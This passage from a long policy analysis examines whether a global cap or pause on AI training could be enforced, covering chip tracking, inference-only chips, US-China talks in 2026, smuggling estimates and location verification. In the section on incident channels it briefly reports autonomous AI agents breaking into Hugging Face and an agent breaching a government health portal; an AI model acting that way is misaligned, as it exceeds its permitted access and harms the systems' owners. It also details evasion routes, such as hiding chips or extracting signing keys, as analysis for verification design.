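A production halt would not remove the millions of training-capable chips that owners already have. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an effective pause would also need controls on the existing supply. Eichengreen and colleagues also concede that the pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

Fithian expects paperwork to make the census possible because AI chips are expensive, and a business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to avoid losing a large tax deduction. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a price of about $30,000 per H100. At that price, $10 million buys roughly 330 chips, so tax records could reveal fairly small clusters.

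They are less useful against smugglers. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the case of a Californian server dealer whom American authorities arrested in October 2026. The indictment alleges that false paperwork helped to send more than $300 million of servers to China. In this and a similar case, investigators traced the shipments only months or years later. Investigators would have time for such work if the census began well before the pause, but they would have no tax returns to check for a military programme.

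Inspectors need to know that the owners of registered chips are running only permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists two possible checks. Inspectors could recompute a sample of the work, or owners could supply zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its contents. Either check would also need a way to detect undeclared calculations. Lui supports work on these tools but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to them. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which would allow some training to continue but is probably harder.

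Fithian admits that the tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable. But the plan relies on them most in its early years, when the stock of training chips is largest. Hidden chips would also outlast the phase-out. If a state hid 100,000 chips and one in ten of those still working failed each year, about 35,000 would still work after a decade.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between inference and training less useful for enforcing limits. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training process then adjusts the model's weights. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the compute, and only the weight adjustments need training chips. Someone evading the limits could therefore generate the attempts on legal inference-only chips and use a small hidden stock of training chips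 for the adjustments.

Suppose a training run needs 10^24 FLOP and 80% of this goes on attempts. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to do the whole run. If the attempts were done elsewhere, the cluster could do the adjustments in under six days, as if it were five times larger.

The strongest defence is to restrict the chips to approved models. In reinforcement learning, the next attempts after each adjustment should come from the new version of the model, and a chip that accepts only approved weights would not load it. A chip with built-in weights couldn't load it either, unless the cheat could express the change as an adapter. Holliday says the chips would block training whether a person or an AI system attempted it. For reinforcement learning, that claim depends heavily on this restriction, because a chip that was merely slow at training would still generate attempts at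 full speed.

The lock would not stop someone from using an approved model's answers to train another model on hidden chips. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor the legal chips' output, which would make the plan somewhat less simple.

### Designing and paying for new chips

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rated the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years. Designers would have to make training on the chips very inefficient, then test whether determined engineers could get round the restriction.

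Taalas says it can adapt its chip design to a new model by changing only two metal layers. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that this helps only with chips that have not yet left the factory. Companies buy the chip and the model together, so if the model becomes obsolete they lose both. Large models are also a problem, because a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips at the density of Taalas's HC1.

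Eichengreen and colleagues reply that model-specific chips are unattractive now because developers replace their models so often. A pause would slow that turnover, so each chip would stay useful for longer. This is a good answer to the commercial objection, but building the weights into the chip creates a safety problem. If someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its owner could not repair the weights and might have to scrap the hardware. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that, without regulation, the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists.

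The pause could begin before the chips are ready. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already order American companies to slow frontier development with little preparation. Until the new chips arrived, enforcement would depend on law and inspection, as in the other plans.

### A state with its own production line

A country that made its own training chips could escape the production halt. Fithian thinks this would be very difficult because the supply chain is so concentrated, and that China, which has come closest, still needs foreign components. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole chain. The proposed pause would last about as long, so a state that started early might finish near its end.

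Fithian also doubts that a state could build such an industry in secret while American and Chinese intelligence services were looking for it. If a superpower did so openly, he thinks other countries could slow it considerably, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing to one. Eichengreen and colleagues rely partly on governments' long-term interests. A government might give up a quick gain from cheating to avoid the losses it would suffer if the agreement collapsed.

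A modest secret chip factory gives its owner little advantage while training chips are still plentiful in every country, but it could give a decisive lead once other countries have phased out their training chips. Monitoring of chip production would therefore have to become stricter as the pause went on.

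## The case that a training cap cannot be enforced, and the lesser agreements proposed instead

The plans described so far assume that governments would accept a limit on training if inspectors could check it well enough. Sceptics reply that a cap restrains only those who obey it, that cheating becomes more valuable as others comply, and that no government will trust its security to inspectors who might miss something. Some prefer less demanding agreements, such as advance notice of large training runs or a hotline for accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline of this kind.

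### Why cheating pays more as others comply

Let p be the chance that the other parties catch a violator in time, G the violator's gain if they don't, and L its loss if they do. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

so the agreement deters a violator only if p is greater than G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, detection has to be 90% likely, and at ninety-nine times it has to be 99% likely.

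A cap tends to raise G. A secret project adds little to its owner's position while every large laboratory is training bigger models, but the same project with the same chips could put its owner alone in front once the others have stopped. Inspectors would then have to detect more violations to maintain the same deterrence, unless the parties also agreed on heavier penalties.

Suppose the government of a complying country thinks that falling decisively behind would be twenty times as bad as the agreement is good. It should then stay in only while it thinks the chance of another country cheating successfully is below 5%. These numbers are invented and no government could measure the real ones, but the cap's supporters concede that detection would be imperfect. Plan A relies on any hidden project being too small to catch up, and a defence ministry would have to risk being wrong about that.

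### The bargain over relative power

Friedman's main objection to Plan A would apply even if every violation could be detected. Washington and Beijing may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects sites with military links, and who gets the gains after a slowdown. Plan A tries to attract China by opening up research on algorithms and giving Chinese firms time to catch up, which Friedman thinks are the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that kept America decisively ahead as containment. There may be no terms that both governments would accept.

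MIRI's draft treaty would not give China American algorithms, but the other half of the objection still applies, because a halt would preserve American companies' lead.

Friedman also points out that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but gives it no reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. Plan A's creators seem to share some of this doubt. By his account, they individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. He adds that they concede, in their own assessment of verification, that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

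His most persuasive argument is about what each government does well. China can direct firms, allocate land and electricity, and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it cannot command companies as quickly. Plan A requires both countries to direct companies quickly and to support independent audits and truthful disclosure. It also requires cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would want something in return.

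Earlier talks between the two governments give the sceptics some support. In May 2024 American officials went to Geneva to discuss the risk of runaway AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The choice of delegates probably made the talks harder. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials.

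The Los Angeles Times describes a similar worry among Americans, that Beijing would win concessions by arguing that it was behind in AI. Washington now believes that earlier agreements, such as the one that brought China into the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage.

Official Chinese statements neither rule out limits nor propose any. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks, a foreign ministry spokesman said they should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators have been blunter, attributing Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the race and predicting tighter American controls (Asia Times, 2026). After the two presidents met again in November, the trade scholar Cui Fan said in Global Times'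 *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Such an arrangement would be close to the deal Friedman expects Beijing to refuse.

American officials hardly deny it. In September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.) He has also said that he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's proposal to place them in third countries as security for the deal.

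Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA reported him as saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both are judging present politics, so their views are good reason not to expect a cap soon, but they don't show that a cap would fail if relations changed.

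### Assurance and secrecy

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

A 2026 article in the security magazine War on the Rocks uses this dispute to explain what could go wrong with AI. No technical expert could have worked out the right number, because each government was deciding how much doubt it could tolerate, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

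The article argues that with AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for a list of the chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, the network traffic and details of the training itself. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The inspected state will therefore restrict what inspectors see. That leaves the other side in doubt, which opponents of the agreement at home can use to demand more access.

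Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can find a forbidden run in monitoring data can also find other things in it. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has kept to the rules might reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and records of power use and hiring. The rival can also store the data and examine it years later with stronger AI, so a government has to judge now what future systems could extract from it.

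The problem is more severe for some technologies than others. The article borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, but a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI data centre falls between the two, because the building is easy to spot but its chips may serve paying customers, permitted research and the armed forces.

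War on the Rocks suggests a possible solution called filterability. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. One possible method is to use chips that confirm cryptographically how they have been used. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. It also doesn't estimate how much a real system would leak, so although it explains how leaks could defeat an agreement, it doesn't show that they would defeat every agreement.

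The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty may point to a compromise, since it banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit that developers could exceed only by using the very largest data centres, which satellites can find. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear explosion is itself the violation, whereas a large data centre may be operating within the limit.

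### Advance notice of large training runs

War on the Rocks examines a bargain that is weaker than a cap. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and allow it to be monitored. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation, but the bargain would not limit how large declared runs could be.

National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both countries would receive narrow reports based on those records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

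Each government would know in advance what its rival was about to train, so it would be less likely to be surprised, or to launch an expensive emergency programme because of a rumour.

In the inequality above, advance notice lowers G, because a country that can legally train whatever it likes gains only surprise by hiding a run. It does not raise p, because a secret run is as hard to find under this agreement as under a cap. Inspectors at declared sites would also need much of the same information. The agreement's advantage over a cap is therefore mostly political.

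Even that advantage depends on what the leading country believes. The article concedes that if a big enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the leader loses by warning its rivals and has no reason to take part. Many in Washington seem to believe that such a lead would bring dominance. Trump said in November that whoever wins in super intelligence "wins". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-takes-all race.

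For anyone who fears superintelligence itself, requiring notice of training runs is also a poor substitute for limiting them, because a developer could announce a dangerous run as required and then carry it out.

Friedman would combine notification with other limited steps: managed visits to declared civilian clusters, joint tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and some relief from export controls in return. He wants the concessions to be reversible and the domestic laws behind them to survive a change of leader. MIRI's gradual route to a treaty also includes notification and verification trials, so the two sides partly agree on where to start, though they disagree about whether the world has time to proceed this slowly.

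### Incident channels

An incident channel would require even less of governments, because it places no restriction on training. It is meant to keep them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Recent incidents show the need for one. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents from one superpower got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

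Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

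Secrecy is also a problem for this channel. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, but a useful warning might have to reveal what an unreleased model can do or which weakness it exploited.

### Preparing the tools before deciding

IFP proposed in August 2026 that the US government should prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. It was responding to the July letter on pacing automated AI research, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed. IFP thinks "pacing" is vague and turns it into a conditional rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks, and treat these as thresholds. If companies passed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further research safer.

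Such a policy would be much weaker than a cap. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today. The thresholds would also be hard for a rival to check, because they concern how a laboratory does its research, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips.

The technical programme would also be useful for a cap. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government body, to lead a consortium with industry to build verification tools, test them on shared hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its consent. IFP chose measures that should cost little, or bring other benefits, if the risks turn out to be small. That is a strong argument for starting now, since the more secure chip features would take years to develop.

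IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend America's lead, which it thinks would give Washington more time and leverage. But if Sullivan is right about how Beijing sees American proposals, these controls would make joint work on verification look more like a trap.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After the Geneva talks failed, the two countries agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026.

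The presidents agreed in May to resume talks between their governments. By then, the two countries' trade negotiators had taken over as the main coordinators on the subject, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis expects the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

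The formal result came on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Under the seventh point of the official Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House published similar terms but said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

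Neither government announced a limit on training or any inspections. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not even clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

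Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. News reports describe a conversation between the two presidents rather than a formal session of the new dialogue.

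Two further results were reported only by American officials. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it appears in no written statement from the meeting. A foreign government would also struggle to check whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

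Part of the difficulty is administrative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results.

### Whether fear could change the terms

Defenders of a cap reply that sceptics treat governments' present aims as fixed. By Friedman's account, *AI 2040* predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once it sees what is at stake. That change would lower G, because a government that expected a secret superintelligence to escape its control would gain nothing by building one. If G is zero or negative, even weak inspection is enough to deter a secret project, and it matters much less who leads.

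Some evidence suggests that fear can prompt governments to act. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model widely seen in government and industry as an unprecedented cyberweapon, had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Sullivan said that the administration's attitude had changed within weeks. Trump had long insisted that regulation would help China, but by November he was promising guardrails.

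But Mythos frightened people largely because of what it could do to computer networks, and a government that fears a weapon may want a better one. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government has more to gain from cheating when it fears a rival's AI and less only when it fears its own, and the events of 2026 provide much less evidence of the second fear.

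Friedman doubts that better understanding would be enough. Chinese leaders might fully grasp the danger and still prefer their own weaker AI to a stronger international project that exposed their research, constrained their armed forces and loosened the Party's control.

The nuclear precedent supports both sides of the argument. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 terrified both superpowers, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban, but not on inspections. By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let American inspectors watch a missile factory. States can come to accept what they once refused, but in this case it took 24 years, and a training cap might not have that long. MIRI's draft works only if it takes effect before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run, and it could take the arrival of such a system to frighten both governments into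 signing.

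## Can the world's AI chips be accounted for?

Enforcing a cap on training, a phase-out of training chips or even a duty to announce large runs requires knowing where the world's AI chips are. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, which no public register covers. The best evidence of how many go missing comes from the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep advanced chips out of China.

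### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a silicon disc called a wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet machines print circuits on it, and the factory cuts it into rectangles called dies, which do the calculations. Other factories stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the dies and HBM on a shared base, using a process that TSMC calls CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can yet match TSMC's scale or quality at this step. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, which they ship to data centres.

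| Step | Main companies | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered, and where each one stands |
| Logic dies | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers processed, and working dies cut from them |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks shipped to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Super Micro, Dell and many others | Chips received, servers shipped, names of buyers |
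| Data centre | Cloud companies and many smaller owners | Installed chips, matched to their serial numbers |

Outsiders can already estimate some of these quantities. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures for the advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM that the leading chip designers used in 2024 and 2025. An inspector with the factories' records should get much more accurate figures.

Records from each step can also be checked against records from the others. Nvidia's B200 contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so a million B200s need eight million stacks. If the memory makers shipped 8.4 million stacks for them, the 400,000 unaccounted for would be enough for 50,000 more chips. To hide those chips, someone would have to falsify the records of several companies in different countries.

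Faulty dies are a weak point because every factory throws some away. Suppose a factory cuts a million dies, of which 70% work, but reports that only 65% do. It has 50,000 working dies that appear in no record. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

Records can also count chips correctly but name the wrong owner. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China, TSMC made nearly three million dies for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Researchers uncovered the scheme in October 2024 when they found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor. A US rule from January 2025 requires chip factories to check their customers more closely, but the committee says designers can avoid it by keeping a chip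 below certain transistor limits.

Tracking is harder at the assembly stage, which involves many more companies. Foxconn, Flex, Jabil and Sanmina assemble AI servers in Mexico, which supplies roughly 40% of America's imports of them, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub*. A chipmaker's sales records may list only the assembler, so a register would also need the assembler's records.

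Koopmanschap and Barten offer a fallback for new chips that doesn't depend on good records. If tracking fails at a factory, governments can stop production there, which is feasible because there are few factories. This is a strong argument, although it assumes that the countries with the factories cooperate. The fallback doesn't cover chips that have already left the factory.

### Who owns the chips already sold

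Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, which attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies and 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to small known companies and unknown owners. The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch. The number of physical chips would be different.

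Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these figures on the revenue chipmakers report. It estimates how many chips that revenue represents, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The published numbers are medians from a simulation. They are good evidence of who has most of the world's computing power, but they are not an inventory, because nobody tracked individual chips to produce them.

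Untraced chips are therefore not necessarily hidden. The 3.36 million is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the large owners' holdings, and Epoch says it has no full breakdown of it. Smaller cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses would fall into this remainder, and their suppliers probably know most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Nobody has tried this, so the figure of a million is their judgement.

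Tracing a chip does not necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. The count also attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer using them.

Counts of the world's AI chips can be imprecise. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had not subtracted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. An error of that size hardly matters for studying market shares, but it matters for enforcement because a million H100-equivalents is enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

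The ownership data run only to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom alone shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 in the chips it makes for Google, a tenth of the total stock at the start of the year.

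This growth makes old counts obsolete, but it also means that a register started late can still cover much of the world's computing power. On the same assumption, a register that had begun with the chips sold in January 2026 would by now cover about 60% of it, though the older chips would still have to be found.

### What export controls show about tracking

Export controls are a fair test of part of the problem, since the American government has been trying to keep certain AI chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

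Epoch reached its estimate by two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The two medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

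Both routes depend on things nobody can observe directly. For the first, Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Agreement with other estimates adds only a little confidence, because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). Epoch's grey-market model borrows from that work, and ChinaTalk's estimate starts from it.

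According to customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ even when both report honestly, but a gap this large is consistent with the separate estimates of smuggling. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, Nvidia said in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

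The smuggled chips may also explain why two estimates of China's share differ. The ownership figures attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, or 5.5% of the total, whereas Epoch's newer estimate from customs and production records, published in October 2026, gives China about 10%. The 1.12 million is close to what Epoch thinks China bought legally or made itself, so it seems to leave out smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 for those brings the share to 8.8%. The two methods are too different for this to prove much, but the numbers are compatible.

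### How chips got past the checks

A register would have to withstand tricks like those alleged in several prosecutions. In December 2025 American authorities announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which one defendant pleaded guilty. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, warehouse workers had relabelled the chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". In a separate case in November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of using a Florida property company as a front.

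The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment alleges that they showed dummy servers to compliance auditors. An inspector who only counted the boxes in a rack could miss this kind of fraud, but would probably catch it by switching on a sample of machines and reading the chips' serial numbers.

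The closest thing to a real inventory is a count of chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 across the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China. Still, comparing imports with installed chips revealed a discrepancy worth investigating.

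Fewer chips might go missing under a treaty than under export controls. Selling banned American chips is legal inside China, so American investigators lose track of them at the border. If China signed a treaty, its own police would look for them too. Penalties could also be heavier, and a register would track every chip, not only those at risk of going to a forbidden country.

But the smugglers in these cases were mostly brokers looking for a profit. A government that wanted a secret stockpile could forge customs papers, order a cloud company to lie and protect everyone involved. Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is half the share that smugglers seem to have moved already. A single cluster of 660,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over four days at 40% utilisation. Today's smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, which makes such a run much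 harder.

### Chips abroad with Chinese users

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, because American controls apply to where the chips go, not who rents them. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres and that ByteDance was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Such arrangements are generally legal, and a Chinese company could train a model this way even if every chip were at its recorded location.

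*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives rough bounds of 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that it mainly shows how little is known. A chip inventory would not narrow it, so an enforcer would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Some American legislators want exported chips to have security features that can detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require such features on advanced chips. Congress had not passed it by April 2026, when the House committee was still calling for its passage. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it was developing optional monitoring software that can report a chip's location, among other things. This might help an honest owner find missing equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

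The most discussed method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Then:

distance ≤ (total time − the chip's processing time) × speed of light ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

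The owner can add delay but cannot remove it. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean a distant chip or a congested network. A smuggler could not make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore by relaying the question through Singapore, because the extra distance would delay the reply. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and give it to a device in Singapore that answers in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protection of this key as the main security problem.

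The method is well suited to catching exports across a continent, but much less suited to catching a state that hides chips at home. Each millisecond of uncertainty about processing time adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance, so the timing might not distinguish a declared data centre from a bunker in the next town. The method also cannot show what a chip is calculating. Most importantly, it cannot locate a chip that never answers, and a missing answer is suspicious only if the chip is already on a register and its owner is required to keep it connected.

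Most existing chips would need an added security processor. Until those are added, inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because distributed training could combine many small sites into one project.

### China's own production

The points above apply best to chips made by TSMC, but Beijing wants a supply chain it controls, though that supply chain's output is small for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips this year, and projects 2% in 2027.

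Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Epoch thinks that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. The House committee quotes an IFP estimate that Chinese HBM production in 2026 would support only 275,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. Inspectors with access to one or two Chinese memory plants could therefore estimate a useful upper limit on the number of new chips, if they also knew how much foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in.

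Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and one version of its Ascend 950 has entered mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The House committee says SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. This seems to conflict with the committee's own account of Chinese factories upgrading older ASML machines to make 7-nanometre AI chips, though the committee may only mean that output is low by TSMC's standards.

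A share this small matters much more to an inspector than it does commercially. If Nvidia sold 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 600,000, about as many as Epoch thinks smugglers have moved in total. If a military programme hid 20,000 Ascend 950s, it would have the equivalent of a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

Chinese factories would also be harder to audit. According to IFP, only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips work, compared with 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A plant that legitimately discards most of what it makes could hide more good dies among its scrap. Every Huawei AI chip that outsiders are known to have taken apart also contained stockpiled foreign components, so a count at SMIC's factories would miss some of Huawei's output.

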